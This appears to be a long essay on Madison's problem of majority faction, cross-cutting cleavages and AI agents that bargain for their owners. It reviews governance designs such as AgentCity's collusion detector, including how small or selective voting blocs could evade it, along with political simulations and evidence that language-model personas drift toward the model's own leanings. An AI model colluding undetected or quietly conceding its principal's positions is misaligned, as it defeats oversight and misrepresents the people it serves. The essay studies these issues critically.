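Software might partly address Dahl's complaint that constitutions depend on people willing to enforce them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes rules for agents that control heating, energy and traffic on behalf of people with conflicting interests. The rules would bind every agent, whoever built it. They would also control how lower rules change, and would be harder to amend than those rules. A separate system would check each command and block forbidden ones before they reached the equipment.

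This could work well for a heating system, though Ghoroghi acknowledges that the checking system can make mistakes and needs oversight. It would be harder in politics because a majority's most dangerous acts are often votes and laws, which people carry out. Software can block a payment from a shared account, but it cannot stop a legislature from passing a tax or make the police protect an unpopular family.

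Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose "a Madisonian architecture for AI." They treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth center of power alongside the people, the state and businesses, and want each to check the others. Some of their checks are local or competitive, such as letting communities veto AI deployments, making an AI system's authority expire unless renewed, and keeping public and open-source alternatives to private models. Others are central, including oversight bodies with subpoena power and a ban on AI decisions in areas such as criminal sentencing.

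Their proposal mostly addresses a different problem from Madison's. It balances AI against other institutions and barely covers one group of citizens using agents against another. Its most relevant idea is a legal duty for those who deploy AI to act in the interest of the people it affects. If this duty covered personal agents, an agent might have to refuse to help its owner plunder a neighbor. It would then be less loyal to its owner, and someone would have to decide what counts as plunder.

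Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026) describes a much more detailed design for an economy of agents with different owners. Agents make the working rules, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes and penalize the owners of agents that misbehave. Each agent casts one ballot ranking all the proposals, and at least 60 percent of agents must vote. Software then rejects the winning proposal if it violates a constitution that humans wrote and agents cannot change.

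The system also looks for conspiracies by comparing agents' rankings and flagging pairs that are unusually similar. It delays a proposal if a suspected bloc holds a critical share of the vote. Ruan and Zhang planned to test four versions of the system, running each ten times with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents, five of which would submit identical rankings. They hoped to detect at least 80 percent of such blocs within two rounds of voting. The April 2026 version of the paper reports no results because the experiments were still running.

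Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that identical rankings are the easiest case to catch. Small groups, or groups that cooperate only on the most important votes, may escape detection. More fundamentally, similar rankings do not distinguish a faction from any other group. Two hundred tenants who want safe wiring will also vote alike, and delaying their proposal would restrict the liberty that Madison refused to sacrifice. The design also assumes that most owners are reasonable. It has no defense if a majority of agents are hostile and the human judges are compromised, a situation close to the one that worried Madison.

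### Simulations with a single operator

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) reports results from a simulated government in a society of 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a mediator and one representing the media. DeepSeek-R1 played the politicians, citizens and media, and GPT-4o played the mediator. The researchers gave the characters traumatic pasts, fears and hidden agendas, then put them through ten legislative sessions that included a 40 percent budget shortfall and a severe water shortage.

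The design allowed for eight combinations of voting system, charter and style of debate. The paper gives average results for three, all with winner-take-all elections.

| Measure | Minimal charter, free debate | Charter of principles, free debate | Charter of principles, mediated debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Power-seeking index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizen welfare | –0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
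| Polarization | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The differences are large, but they are only weak evidence for constitutional limits. The charter was a set of instructions, added to the prompts of the legislators and the executive, to include minorities, state trade-offs and put public welfare first. It did not limit what the agents could do, as a veto or a court would have. The index also searches speeches and bills for phrases that suggest a grab for power, and agents told to include minorities will probably use fewer such phrases even if their aims are the same. The results provide no evidence about proportional representation, and Srinivasan and Patapati ran each combination only a few times.

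A single operator can still learn from such a simulation. A researcher can rerun a society of agents with one rule changed and everything else the same, which nobody can do with a country. A rule that fails even among agents the operator told to cooperate is unlikely to succeed among rivals. The researcher can also find loopholes and procedures that never reach a decision.

The operator cannot learn from this how often real owners would try to defeat the rules, because the operator chooses the agents' personalities in advance. In the AgentCity plan, 60 percent of the agents are cooperative, 25 percent are self-interested and 15 percent are hostile. Real owners could switch models, give secret instructions, or buy a better agent after losing a vote. The plan also simulates the human judges, so no owner can bribe them or refuse to pay a fine.

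The operator's definition of success can also remove the conflict. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) places two teams of three agents in a small grid world for 40 turns. An overseer eliminates four of the six agents, and the society succeeds only if at least one member of each team survives and both teams finish their projects. Each team therefore has a reason to keep some of the other team alive, unlike a majority that wants a minority's land.

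A more informative test would give each agent to a different team of people, pay each team according to how well its agent does, and let the teams modify their agents between rounds. It should also let a majority try to amend or ignore the constitution, since real majorities can do both.

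## Do cross-cutting cleavages restrain conflict? Measures and evidence

Pluralists and most of their critics agree that a minority is safer where cleavages cross-cut. Researchers have tested this by scoring countries on how far their cleavages cross-cut and checking whether countries with higher scores have less conflict. The results support the pluralists on civil war but partly contradict them on riots. Very few studies examine what Madison feared most, a majority that uses the law to take what it wants.

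### Measuring how far cleavages cross-cut

Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed the simplest index in *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970). It is the share of all pairs of people in a society whom one cleavage puts together and the other separates, such as two workers of different religions.

Suppose a society has 25 Catholic workers, 25 Protestant workers, 25 Catholic owners and 25 Protestant owners. These 100 people form 4,950 pairs. Pairing each Catholic worker with each Protestant worker gives 625 pairs who share a class but not a religion, and the owners add another 625. Likewise, 1,250 pairs share a religion but not a class. The index is therefore 2,500 divided by 4,950, or about 0.505.

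Now suppose the four groups number 40, 10, 10 and 40, so that most workers are Catholic and most owners are Protestant. Only 400 pairs of workers now differ in religion. The owners, the Catholics and the Protestants each include another 400 mixed pairs, so the total is 1,600 and the index falls to 0.323.

Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, pointed out that this index also depends on how many groups there are and how large they are. He wanted to measure only the relation between the two cleavages, meaning how much a person's class reveals about their religion. His index is

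1 − √(χ² / nm)

where n is the number of people and m is one less than the number of groups on the cleavage that has fewer of them. To find χ², take the number of people in each combination of class and religion, subtract the number one would expect if the cleavages were unrelated, square the difference, divide by the expected number, and add up the results.

With four groups of 25, every group has the expected size, so χ² is zero and the index is 1, its highest value. With groups of 40, 10, 10 and 40, each differs from the expected 25 by 15, so each adds 225/25, or 9, to χ², for a total of 36. Since n is 100 and m is 1, the square root of χ²/(nm) is 0.6 and the index is 0.4.

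Klaus Desmet, Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and Romain Wacziarg compared ethnic groups with opinions in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (2017). One of their measures, the fixation index from population genetics, is the share of a society's disagreement that lies between groups. In the example of 40, 10, 10 and 40, if class is the group and religion is the answer to a survey question, two people drawn at random from the whole society give different answers half the time, and two people of the same class do so 32 percent of the time. Disagreement within classes is therefore 64 percent of the total, which leaves 36 percent between them. A high value means that cleavages reinforce each other, so this index runs in the opposite direction from the other two. With two groups and two answers, it equals the square of the 0.6 in Selway's formula.

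Desmet and his colleagues used surveys from 76 countries and found that most disagreement about values lies within ethnic groups. But countries where ethnicity and values overlapped more tended to have more civil conflict and provide fewer public goods. Their approach comes closer than the others to measuring Madison's first obstacle, because it records opinions as well as group membership.

The indices can disagree, and each can give a society a good score that it hardly deserves.

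| Catholic workers, Protestant workers, Catholic owners, Protestant owners | Rae and Taylor | Selway | Fixation index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.505 | 1 | 0 |
| 40, 10, 10, 40 | 0.323 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 81, 9, 9, 1 | 0.298 | 1 | 0 |
| 50, 0, 50, 0 | 0.505 | 1 | undefined |

In the third society, 81 people belong to the majority on both cleavages and can together win every vote without help. It still gets a perfect score on Selway's index, because knowing people's class doesn't help predict their religion. In the fourth, everybody is Catholic, so nobody has a religious reason to change sides. But it gets the same score as the first society on Rae and Taylor's index, and a 1 by convention on Selway's, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

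Real countries have the same problem. On Selway's index for ethnicity and religion, Latin America averages about 0.9, compared with a world average of 0.72, largely because so many people there are Catholic. Israel has the lowest score, 0.05, because nearly all its Hebrew speakers are Jewish and most of its Arabic speakers are Muslim. Switzerland scores 0.70. Its French and German speakers include many Catholics and Protestants, but almost all its Italian speakers are Catholic.

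Selway's index also treats all cleavages as equally important and compares only two at a time. The scores come from opinion surveys, which researchers seldom conduct during a war. The data cover only 37 of the 61 countries where a civil or ethnic war began between 1946 and 2008.

### Fewer civil wars where cleavages cross-cut

In Sri Lanka, most Sinhalese are Buddhist and most Tamils are Hindu, and the two groups fought a civil war for 26 years. In India, by contrast, Muslims usually speak the same language as the Hindus around them. Gubler, Selway and Varshney (2016) point out in *Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence* that strong demands for secession in India have come from states such as Nagaland and Mizoram, where ethnicity, religion and region coincide.

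Selway's *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2010) tested this pattern across countries. Selway scored each country on ethnicity and religion and compared the scores with the outbreak of civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in battle, controlling for other causes such as income and oil. Measures of ethnic or religious diversity alone did not predict war, but cross-cutting was a significant predictor in combination with ethnic diversity. This makes sense because a shared religion can connect ethnic groups only where there is more than one ethnic group.

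The largest estimate comes from Gubler and Selway (2012), who studied more than 100 countries and added class and region. On average, civil war was nearly twelve times less likely to break out where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity. For example, if a country with reinforcing cleavages had a 2.4 percent chance of civil war each year, dividing that by twelve would lower it to 0.2 percent, and the risk over thirty years would fall from about 52 percent to about 6 percent.

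Gubler and Selway give three reasons why rebel leaders have trouble in a cross-cutting society. Fewer people identify with the cause, the leaders have less control over those who might refuse to join, and members of the group find it harder to communicate. The first reason concerns what people want, while the other two are difficulties of organizing, which belong to Madison's second obstacle. Agents could let a scattered group communicate as easily as one that lives in a single province, and could perhaps keep track of who had refused to help. Some of the protection that researchers credit to cross-cutting cleavages may therefore depend on difficulties that agents would remove. The studies do not separate the three reasons, so nobody knows how much protection would remain.

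War can also make cleavages coincide. After the division of Cyprus in 1974, nearly all Greek Cypriots lived in the south and nearly all Turkish Cypriots in the north, so a survey taken later would find that ethnicity and region coincide. Most of the surveys behind these scores date from the 1980s or later, whereas the war records begin in the 1940s. Selway replies that people seldom change their religion or ethnicity, and that scores hardly moved in countries with repeated surveys. This reply is reasonable for religion but weak for region, because people can flee from one region to another.

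Research on inequality agrees with the studies of cross-cutting cleavages, and it fits Madison's view of property as a source of faction better than it first appears to. The political scientist Mark Lichbach surveyed 43 studies in 1989 and found no consistent relation between inequality among individuals and political conflict. Inequality between ethnic groups has a clearer effect, as one would expect if property divides people most dangerously when it follows another cleavage. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) mapped the wealth and territory of ethnic groups around the world and found that, in very unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups with wealth near the national average.

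*Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (Selway 2017) reviews more than fifty studies of inequality between groups. The only conclusion Selway considered certain was that economic and political inequality between a country's ethnic groups makes civil war more likely. He found the evidence on riots inconsistent, even within the same country.

Civil war is also a poor measure of domination by a majority. The rebels usually come from a minority that feels mistreated, so the data mostly record how minorities react. A society where the majority has left its victims too weak to rebel counts as peaceful, as the segregated American South would.

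### Deadlier riots in Indonesia

Riots in which a majority attacks a minority are closer to Madison's fear, although he was concerned with majorities that oppress minorities through law. Gubler and colleagues studied violence between Muslims and Christians in 15 Indonesian provinces from 1997 to 2014. For each of the 246 regencies (local districts) in those provinces, they used health surveys to measure how far religion cross-cut income and neighborhood.

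Religion and income cross-cut more in the districts with deadlier violence. The study's estimate implies that a district scoring 0.2 higher on Selway's index would have about 16 times as many deaths. The number of violent incidents showed no such relation, so the difference was in how many people died once violence began. Neighborhood mixing was also linked to more violence, mainly in cities, where a district scoring 0.3 higher for mixing had about 2.5 times as many deaths and 1.8 times as many incidents. In the countryside, mixing had no consistent effect on the number of incidents.

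The explanation is that where a minority is as prosperous as the majority, its members compete with the majority for good jobs as well as bad ones, so people of every class may feel their status is threatened. In the city of Poso, Christians had long held most government jobs. Muslim migrants gradually became the majority and won more of these jobs, and cocoa farming made many of them richer. Then the Asian financial crisis struck, unemployment rose as high as 50 percent, and large riots began in 1998.

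This seriously challenges the idea that cross-cutting cleavages always calm people, but the estimate of 16 times is too large to take literally. More than half of the districts had no deaths, while one district had 1,992, nearly a third of the total. The worst violence was in rural North Maluku, between villages that were almost entirely Muslim or almost entirely Christian. The relation was statistically significant only during the most violent years, up to 2003.

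In Poso, rapid change may have mattered more than equality. Gubler and colleagues acknowledge that they measured each district's cleavages only once, so they cannot say whether groups that had been equal for a century would fight in the same way. They also expect different results where the majority is poor.

The mechanism matters for agents even if the size of the effect is uncertain. People who share a class but not a religion can be rivals as well as allies. An agent that searches for common interests between a Catholic and a Protestant shopkeeper would find that they have a reason to oppose a tax together, and also that each has a reason to want the other's shop closed.

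### Joking cousins in Mali

Comparisons between places always leave some doubt about what causes what, so an experiment on voters in Mali is especially useful. Families there inherit joking alliances with families of certain other surnames. People with allied surnames call each other cousins, trade standard insults and expect favors from each other. A surname often reveals a person's ethnic group too, so it can signal an ethnic tie, a joking tie, both or neither.

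Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, took advantage of this by showing roughly 800 people in Bamako, the capital, a video of a politician's speech. Everyone heard the same speech, but the researchers randomly varied the speaker's surname. Viewers preferred candidates from their own ethnic group and also preferred joking cousins. A cousin from another ethnic group did about as well as a non-cousin from the viewer's own group.

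Dunning and Harrison argue that both kinds of tie make a politician's promises more believable. Since the two ties cut across each other, neither becomes the main basis for voting, which helps explain why Mali's parties do not follow ethnic lines. Because the surnames were assigned at random, this is the best evidence that a cross-cutting tie changes political judgments. But the viewers rated an imaginary candidate and had nothing at stake. In 2012 Tuareg separatists began a war in northern Mali, where ethnicity and region largely coincide.

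Agents could also make a politician's promises more credible by putting down a deposit that voters would collect if a promise was broken. Voters would then have less need to trust a cousin or a member of their own group. That could weaken ethnic voting, which would be welcome, but it would also weaken the joking tie that restrains ethnic voting.

This kind of tie may not work everywhere. *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict* (Robertson and Pop-Eleches, 2011) concluded from survey experiments in Kyrgyzstan that cross-cutting cleavages are not enough to produce cooperation between ethnic groups, and that much depends on how the cleavages fit together.

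A study of domination would have to count how often each group loses. In 2009 the political scientist Zoltan Hajnal did this for American elections, counting how often voters of each race had supported the losing candidate. Black voters lost more consistently than any other group. Counting how often each group loses on laws and budgets, in many countries with different cleavages, would test the pluralists' main claim far better than counting wars.

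### Are cleavages becoming more reinforcing?

If cross-cutting cleavages do protect minorities, it matters whether they are already disappearing before agents arrive. DellaPosta (2020), in *Pluralistic Collapse*, examined US data from the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2016. Earlier researchers had mostly studied a short list of political issues. DellaPosta compared polarization to an oil spill that spreads to new subjects, and therefore included every opinion question that the survey had asked often enough.

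He had 219 questions, on subjects from gun control to astrology. He treated each question as a point in a network and linked two points more strongly if people's answers to one predicted their answers to the other. A computer program then sorted the questions into clusters. Many small clusters would mean that people who disagree about one subject might agree about many others.

The two largest clusters contained 54 percent of the questions in 1972 and 69 percent by 2016. Questions that had joined them included whether most people can be trusted and whether elderly parents should live with their children. A measure of how sharply the clusters separate rose by about 12 percent. It rose by 11 percent even when DellaPosta removed party and ideology from the network, so the change was not just due to people choosing the party that suited them.

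"Collapse" is too strong a word for these changes, which DellaPosta himself calls modest. When he repeated the analysis on thousands of resampled versions of the data, the growth of the two largest clusters was not clearly different from zero, though the sharper separation was. He also had to estimate many of the links, because the survey did not ask every question every year.

Other studies of the same period suggest that parties changed first. Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman (2008) tracked opinions on 47 issues and found that they increasingly matched people's party, while the correlation between opinions on different issues hardly rose. Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy (2021) extended the analysis to 2016 and found that this correlation had started to rise as well, mostly after 2004.

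Race and party cross-cut each other more in the 2024 presidential election than in 2020. According to a 2025 Pew Research Center study, Donald Trump's share of Hispanic voters rose from 36 to 48 percent, and his share of Black voters rose from 8 to 15 percent. But education divided the parties sharply. Trump won 56 percent of voters without a four-year degree and 41 percent of those with one.

Education has become a major political division in Western Europe too. In *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*, Hooghe and Marks (2024) measured how far a social group is overrepresented among a party's voters. If workers are 60 percent of a country but 80 percent of a party's voters, the party scores 20 points. They found that green and socially liberal parties attract people with more education, while nationalist and traditionalist parties attract those with less.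 These newer parties now depend on education about as strongly as social democratic parties in Norway, Britain and Germany depended on class in the 1950s, though they win a considerably smaller share of the vote. Education also strongly divides the Democrats and Republicans.

This score rises when one cleavage becomes more important to a party, which doesn't mean that two cleavages reinforce each other. When a factory worker leaves the social democrats for a nationalist party, education matters more and class matters less, so the new division may cut across the old one between workers and owners. But Hooghe and Marks expect education to line up with occupation and gender, because one side consists disproportionately of educated women in social and cultural professions and the other of less educated men in production jobs. Europe's new cleavage thus seems to cut across one old division and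 reinforce several others.

### Politics also shapes cleavages

All these trends raise the question of whether cleavages shape politics or the reverse. DellaPosta notes that partisans often learn what to think about a new issue from other members of their party, so people may hold two opinions together only because politicians have linked them.

The clearest example comes from the border between Zambia and Malawi, where the Chewa and the Tumbuka live on both sides. Daniel Posner (2004) compared villages across the border and found that the two peoples were political opponents in Malawi and allies in Zambia, although their cultural differences were the same in both countries. He attributed the difference to the groups' size, since each is large enough in Malawi to be a useful base for a national politician, while in Zambia both are small and belong to a larger eastern alliance.

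An index that treated the division between Chewa and Tumbuka as equally important in both countries would miss this. If politicians mobilize the divisions that help them win, agents could also change which divisions matter. A group too small or scattered to interest a politician today might be worth recruiting when finding its members takes no effort. This could add cleavages that cut across the existing ones, or it could help a majority find a division that excludes exactly the people it wants to leave out.

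Easier contact may itself deepen divisions. *The hidden cost of increased social connectivity* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a computer model by Stefan Thurner, Markus Hofer and Jan Korbel in which communities split into hostile camps once people have more than a certain number of social ties. The average number of close friendships nearly doubled over the two decades in which polarization rose. That timing fits the model, but many other things changed in those years. An agent's contacts also differ from friendships, because an agent can negotiate with a million strangers without its owner hearing any of their opinions.

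### What data on agents' alliances would have to contain

Every result so far comes from people, who needed time and effort to find allies, persuade them and keep them. The surveys do not measure how much that effort restrained conflict, so researchers cannot adjust the old numbers to fit agents. The same indices could still describe alliances among agents if researchers had the right records.

Measuring how far cleavages cross-cut requires at least a record of which side each agent took on two issues, with a code that identifies the same agent each time. If each issue has two sides, Selway's index can be calculated from four totals, one for each combination of sides. Rae and Taylor's index is a share of pairs of agents, so it can be estimated from a sample. A country of 100 million agents has about five quadrillion pairs, but a random sample of 10,000 pairs would usually give the index to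 within 0.01.

Researchers would also need to know what the owners thought before their agents began to bargain. Suppose 100 owners divide into four groups of 25 by whether they support a tax and whether they support school funding. Their opinions score 0.505 on Rae and Taylor's index and 1 on Selway's. Their agents then make a deal under which 75 of them back both proposals and the other 25 oppose both. Both indices are zero when calculated from the agents' positions, although no owner has changed an opinion. The difference between the two sets of scores would measure how far the bargaining had turned a cross-cutting society into two camps.

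A single vote would not be enough to identify a cleavage, so the records should show how long each alliance survived, whether its members could leave, and how much was at stake for them. They should also include offers that agents refused, because otherwise a society where nobody wanted to exclude the minority would look the same as one where many tried and failed. Recording each owner's wealth, region and agent supplier would let researchers check whether alliances follow any of these lines.

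Suppliers such as Meta and OpenAI would be the natural source of such records, but a full list of who is willing to join whom would be valuable to anyone trying to assemble a majority. Independent researchers could instead use random samples and coded identities, although a small group might still be recognizable from its positions.

Even with complete records, we could not tell whether agents had caused the alliances. An experiment could settle this on a small scale. Researchers could recruit several hundred homeowners' associations, ask all the members what they want, and give agents that can form alliances to a randomly chosen half of the associations. After a year or two, they could compare how often the same households had lost, and how much money those households had lost, in associations with and without the agents.

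## Does cross-pressure moderate an AI agent?

The studies of war and riots compare whole societies, but the theory they test starts with individuals. In the cross-cutting society of a hundred voters, a Catholic owner sides with other owners on the tax and with Catholic workers on the schools. Pluralists expect such people to be more moderate than those who have the same allies on every issue. An agent that bargains for a Catholic owner has none of these ties itself, so whether it would also be moderate depends on what makes people moderate.

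There are four plausible explanations:

- Someone with mixed interests loses something if either side wins completely, and so prefers a compromise.
- Conflicting loyalties cause inner discomfort, which makes people hesitate, decide late or stay out of politics.
- People with friends on both sides keep quiet for fear of offending them.
- People who talk to both sides know more of the other side's reasons and find its demands easier to tolerate.

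Mixed interests and better knowledge affect what people will accept. Discomfort and fear mostly make people participate less, which is a strange kind of moderation because it leaves the decisions to people without such doubts.

### Evidence from voters

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. They reported in *The People's Choice* (1944) that people under conflicting pressures from class, family tradition or friends took longer to choose a candidate. Lazarsfeld's next election study, in Elmira, New York, traced political influence mainly to relatives, friends and co-workers, as Oberschall (2022) recalls. *The American Voter* (1960) added that people with conflicting feelings voted with less enthusiasm and were somewhat less likely to vote.

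Other researchers then failed to find the effect. In 1971 the sociologist Patrick Horan reanalyzed the Elmira data and a national survey from 1956, and argued that the earlier studies had confused the effect of conflicting group memberships with the separate effect of each membership. Suppose 90 percent of Protestant owners vote, 80 percent of Catholic owners, 80 percent of Protestant workers and 70 percent of Catholic workers. The cross-pressured groups are the Catholic owners and the Protestant workers. Catholic owners vote less than Protestant owners, which looks like the result of cross-pressure, but Catholic workers also vote less than Protestant workers. In this example Catholics vote less than Protestants, and workers less than owners. Cross-pressure has no effect of its own, since the two cross-pressured groups average 80 percent and so do the other two.

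*Status Inconsistency, Cross-Pressures, and Voting* (Books, 1972) likewise found that cross-pressure did little to explain who voted for the left in 1968. By the late 1970s most researchers had abandoned the idea.

Another weakness of the older studies was that they inferred pressure from group membership. A Catholic businessman may never talk politics with a Catholic who disagrees with him. The political scientist Diana Mutz therefore used surveys that asked people whom they talked to about politics and how far they agreed. One, from 1996, covered 780 people and more than 1,700 of their discussion partners. In *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*, Mutz (2002) reported that people who heard more disagreement were less likely to vote, took part in fewer campaign activities and chose a candidate later. This held even among people who were equally interested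 in politics and equally loyal to a party.

Mutz also tried to separate ambivalence from fear of offending friends. She measured ambivalence by how strongly people felt about their two preferred candidates and how similar those feelings were. In most comparisons, controlling for ambivalence reduced the effect of disagreement only slightly. She then looked at people who said they avoided political talk because they disliked arguments, feared making enemies or worried about what others would think. Disagreement discouraged these people from voting far more than it discouraged others. It also made them more ambivalent, but had little effect on the ambivalence of people who didn't mind conflict.

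Mutz's conclusion that people withdraw mainly to protect their friendships is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only one survey allowed her to test both explanations together, and only for whether people intended to vote. Oddly, disagreement also discouraged voting, which is private, about as much as it discouraged public activities. She suggests that voters expect someone to ask whom they voted for.

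In *Cross Pressure Scores*, Ted Brader, Joshua Tucker and Andrew Therriault (2014) returned to group memberships but combined many of them into one score for each person. These scores were related to political participation as the theory predicts. But *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation* (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) combined 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.002, practically zero. The topic, setting and research method made no difference. This is the best evidence against a general effect, although an average of zero could still result from opposite effects on people who hate arguments and people who enjoy them.

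Mutz (2025) revised part of her earlier account in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, which repeated the 1996 survey in 2020. The average number of people an American discussed politics with had risen from 1.66 to 2.01. Nearly all the added partners were like-minded, and the number of opponents hardly changed. Willingness to uphold the civil liberties of disliked groups fell by about 9 percent, and the gap between how many reasons people could give for their own side and for the other side more than doubled.

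People who talked to many like-minded partners were less tolerant and more likely to vote, while the number of opponents they talked to mattered much less. Mutz acknowledges that intolerant people may choose like-minded friends. But if the friends cause the intolerance, an agent that introduced its principal to many new allies could make that person less tolerant, even if they kept all their friends on the other side.

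### Which of these survive delegation

An agent has no friendships to protect, so it can oppose a neighbor's plan more freely than its principal, who may have to meet that neighbor at church the next day. Some fear of opposing a neighbor will remain, though, if neighbors can find out what each other's agents have done. Whether agents' alliances are secret or public could therefore affect how moderate the agents are, apart from how well anyone can enforce the alliances.

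An agent need not feel inner discomfort either. A person who plans a campaign with the owners on Monday and with the Catholic workers on Tuesday may begin to feel like a traitor to both. An agent can join both the owners' alliance against the tax and the Catholic alliance for the schools, keep the two apart, and push as hard in each as a member with no ties to the other side. People's memberships would then cross-cut as much as before, but nobody at the owners' meeting would speak up for the workers.

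However, an agent that never withdraws may make politics more moderate in another way. The cross-cutting society has 36 Catholic workers, 16 Protestant owners and 48 cross-pressured voters. If two-thirds of the 48 stayed home, only 68 people would vote, and the 36 Catholic workers would be a majority and could pass both measures alone. If agents made sure that all 48 took part, the Catholic workers would need partners again. No study suggests that cross-pressure keeps so many people at home, but a smaller change could still matter in a close vote.

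### A baker pulled both ways

Mixed interests survive delegation because they belong to the principal. Suppose Maria is a Catholic who owns a bakery. A tax on business owners would cost her $3,000 a year, and public funding for Catholic schools would save her $5,000 in fees.

| Outcome | Tax paid | Fees saved | Maria's gain or loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither measure passes | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the tax passes | $3,000 | $0 | –$3,000 |
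| Only the school funding passes | $0 | $5,000 | +$5,000 |
| Both pass | $3,000 | $5,000 | +$2,000 |
| Both pass, with the tax doubled | $6,000 | $5,000 | –$1,000 |

If the Catholic workers ask Maria to support both measures, her agent can accept, since she would be $2,000 better off than with neither. But it should refuse if they raise the tax above $5,000. A Catholic worker who doesn't pay the tax has no such limit. As long as the workers need Maria's vote, her limit also protects the Protestant owners from a higher tax. The owners could win her over by offering half the school funding and no tax, which is worth $2,500 to her.

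None of this requires Maria or her agent to feel torn, so this part of the pluralist theory fits agents very well. But the agent has to consider both issues together. Suppose it joins one alliance to defeat the tax and another to pass the school funding, hoping for the full $5,000. If the tax was going to pay for the schools, defeating it also defeats the school funding, and Maria loses the $2,000 she could have had. An agent may have good reason to keep its allies from learning about each other, but it should not ignore one alliance when it negotiates in the other.

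The workers could also get Maria's vote more cheaply by exempting bakeries from the tax. She would then gain $5,000 however much the other owners paid, so her agent would have no financial reason to object to any rate. Endres and Panagopoulos note in *Cross-Pressure and Voting Behavior* that campaigns already target partisans who disagree with their own party on an issue. Agents could go further and offer each of these people a personal exemption. Mixed interests restrain a majority much less when it can tailor its laws this way, so a rule that taxes must apply equally to everyone in the same position could matter more in a society with agents.

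Maria also wants some things that have no price. She may not want a Protestant friend's shop to close, even if that would save her money, and an agent with access only to her accounts will miss this.

### How language models behave under conflicting pulls

Maria's example assumes an agent that reliably pursues her interests, but today's agents run on language models, which have political leanings of their own. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had models play Republicans and Democrats in debates about guns, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They told a third participant only that it was an American, so its views showed the model's own leaning. The partisans moved towards this third position during the debates, even when the third participant was absent.

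On every topic except immigration, the model leaned towards the Democrats, so the Republican characters moved the most towards the other side. Pairs of Republican characters also became more moderate as they talked, whereas like-minded people usually make each other more extreme. When the researchers gave a model less than ten minutes of extra training to make it lean Republican, the same characters drifted towards Republican views instead.

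A Republican whose agent drifts in this way has given up ground in a compromise that nobody negotiated, though an observer might call the result moderation. The models were also weak by current standards, and their instructions described a character in a few sentences, far less than a personal agent could know about its principal. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drift among Republican characters in somewhat newer models, but on some topics, characters from the same party hardened each other's views.

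Cross-pressured people may be especially hard for a model to represent. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) tested personas, descriptions of people for a model to imitate. Some personas combined traits that seldom go together, such as being liberal and wanting more military spending. Models were on average 9.7 percent less steerable towards these personas than towards more typical ones, and the problem was worst in politics. A likely reason is that models infer a person's views from their group. An agent that made this mistake with Maria might treat her as a typical owner and oppose the school funding she wants. If many agents did the same, their alliances would follow class more closely than their principals' opinions do.

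Support for the center also shrinks in simulated elections. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) recreated South Korea's 2017 presidential election with agents based on census data. The agents gave 98.6 percent of their votes to two candidates who together won 65.1 percent in the real election. The centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4 percent in the real election but only 0.9 percent in the simulation. Part of the error may come from hindsight, since the models learned from texts that treat the winner as the obvious choice.

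In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models had trouble predicting when members would abstain. A real member whose national party disagrees with their European group may abstain to avoid offending either one. The national party controls whether they can run again, and the group affects their career in parliament. A model playing that member faces no such consequences. The speeches the researchers gave the models were nearly all for or against a proposal, which may also have discouraged abstentions.

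Cross-pressure is also supposed to work by exposing people to the other side's reasons. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tests whether models respond to reasons as people do. It uses data from 526 American voters who met in 2019 to discuss policy after reading balanced briefings. The voters' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab gave the same briefings to model personas based on these voters.

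| | Change in hostility |
|---|---:|
| Human voters | –0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | –1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | –1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | –1.42 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the voters also talked to each other while the personas only read. But that difference does not easily explain the result of a follow-up test, in which Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as chess and the history of pasta. The hostility of both the GPT-5.1 and the Gemini personas fell by 0.75 points, so a persona can become less hostile for reasons unrelated to anyone's arguments. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason not to take a model's moderation as a sign that it has understood both sides.

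Groups of agents can also agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), agents that started from real people's beliefs reached agreement more often than the people had, to the detriment of minority positions. The task was a reasoning problem, so the result may not carry over to political disputes.

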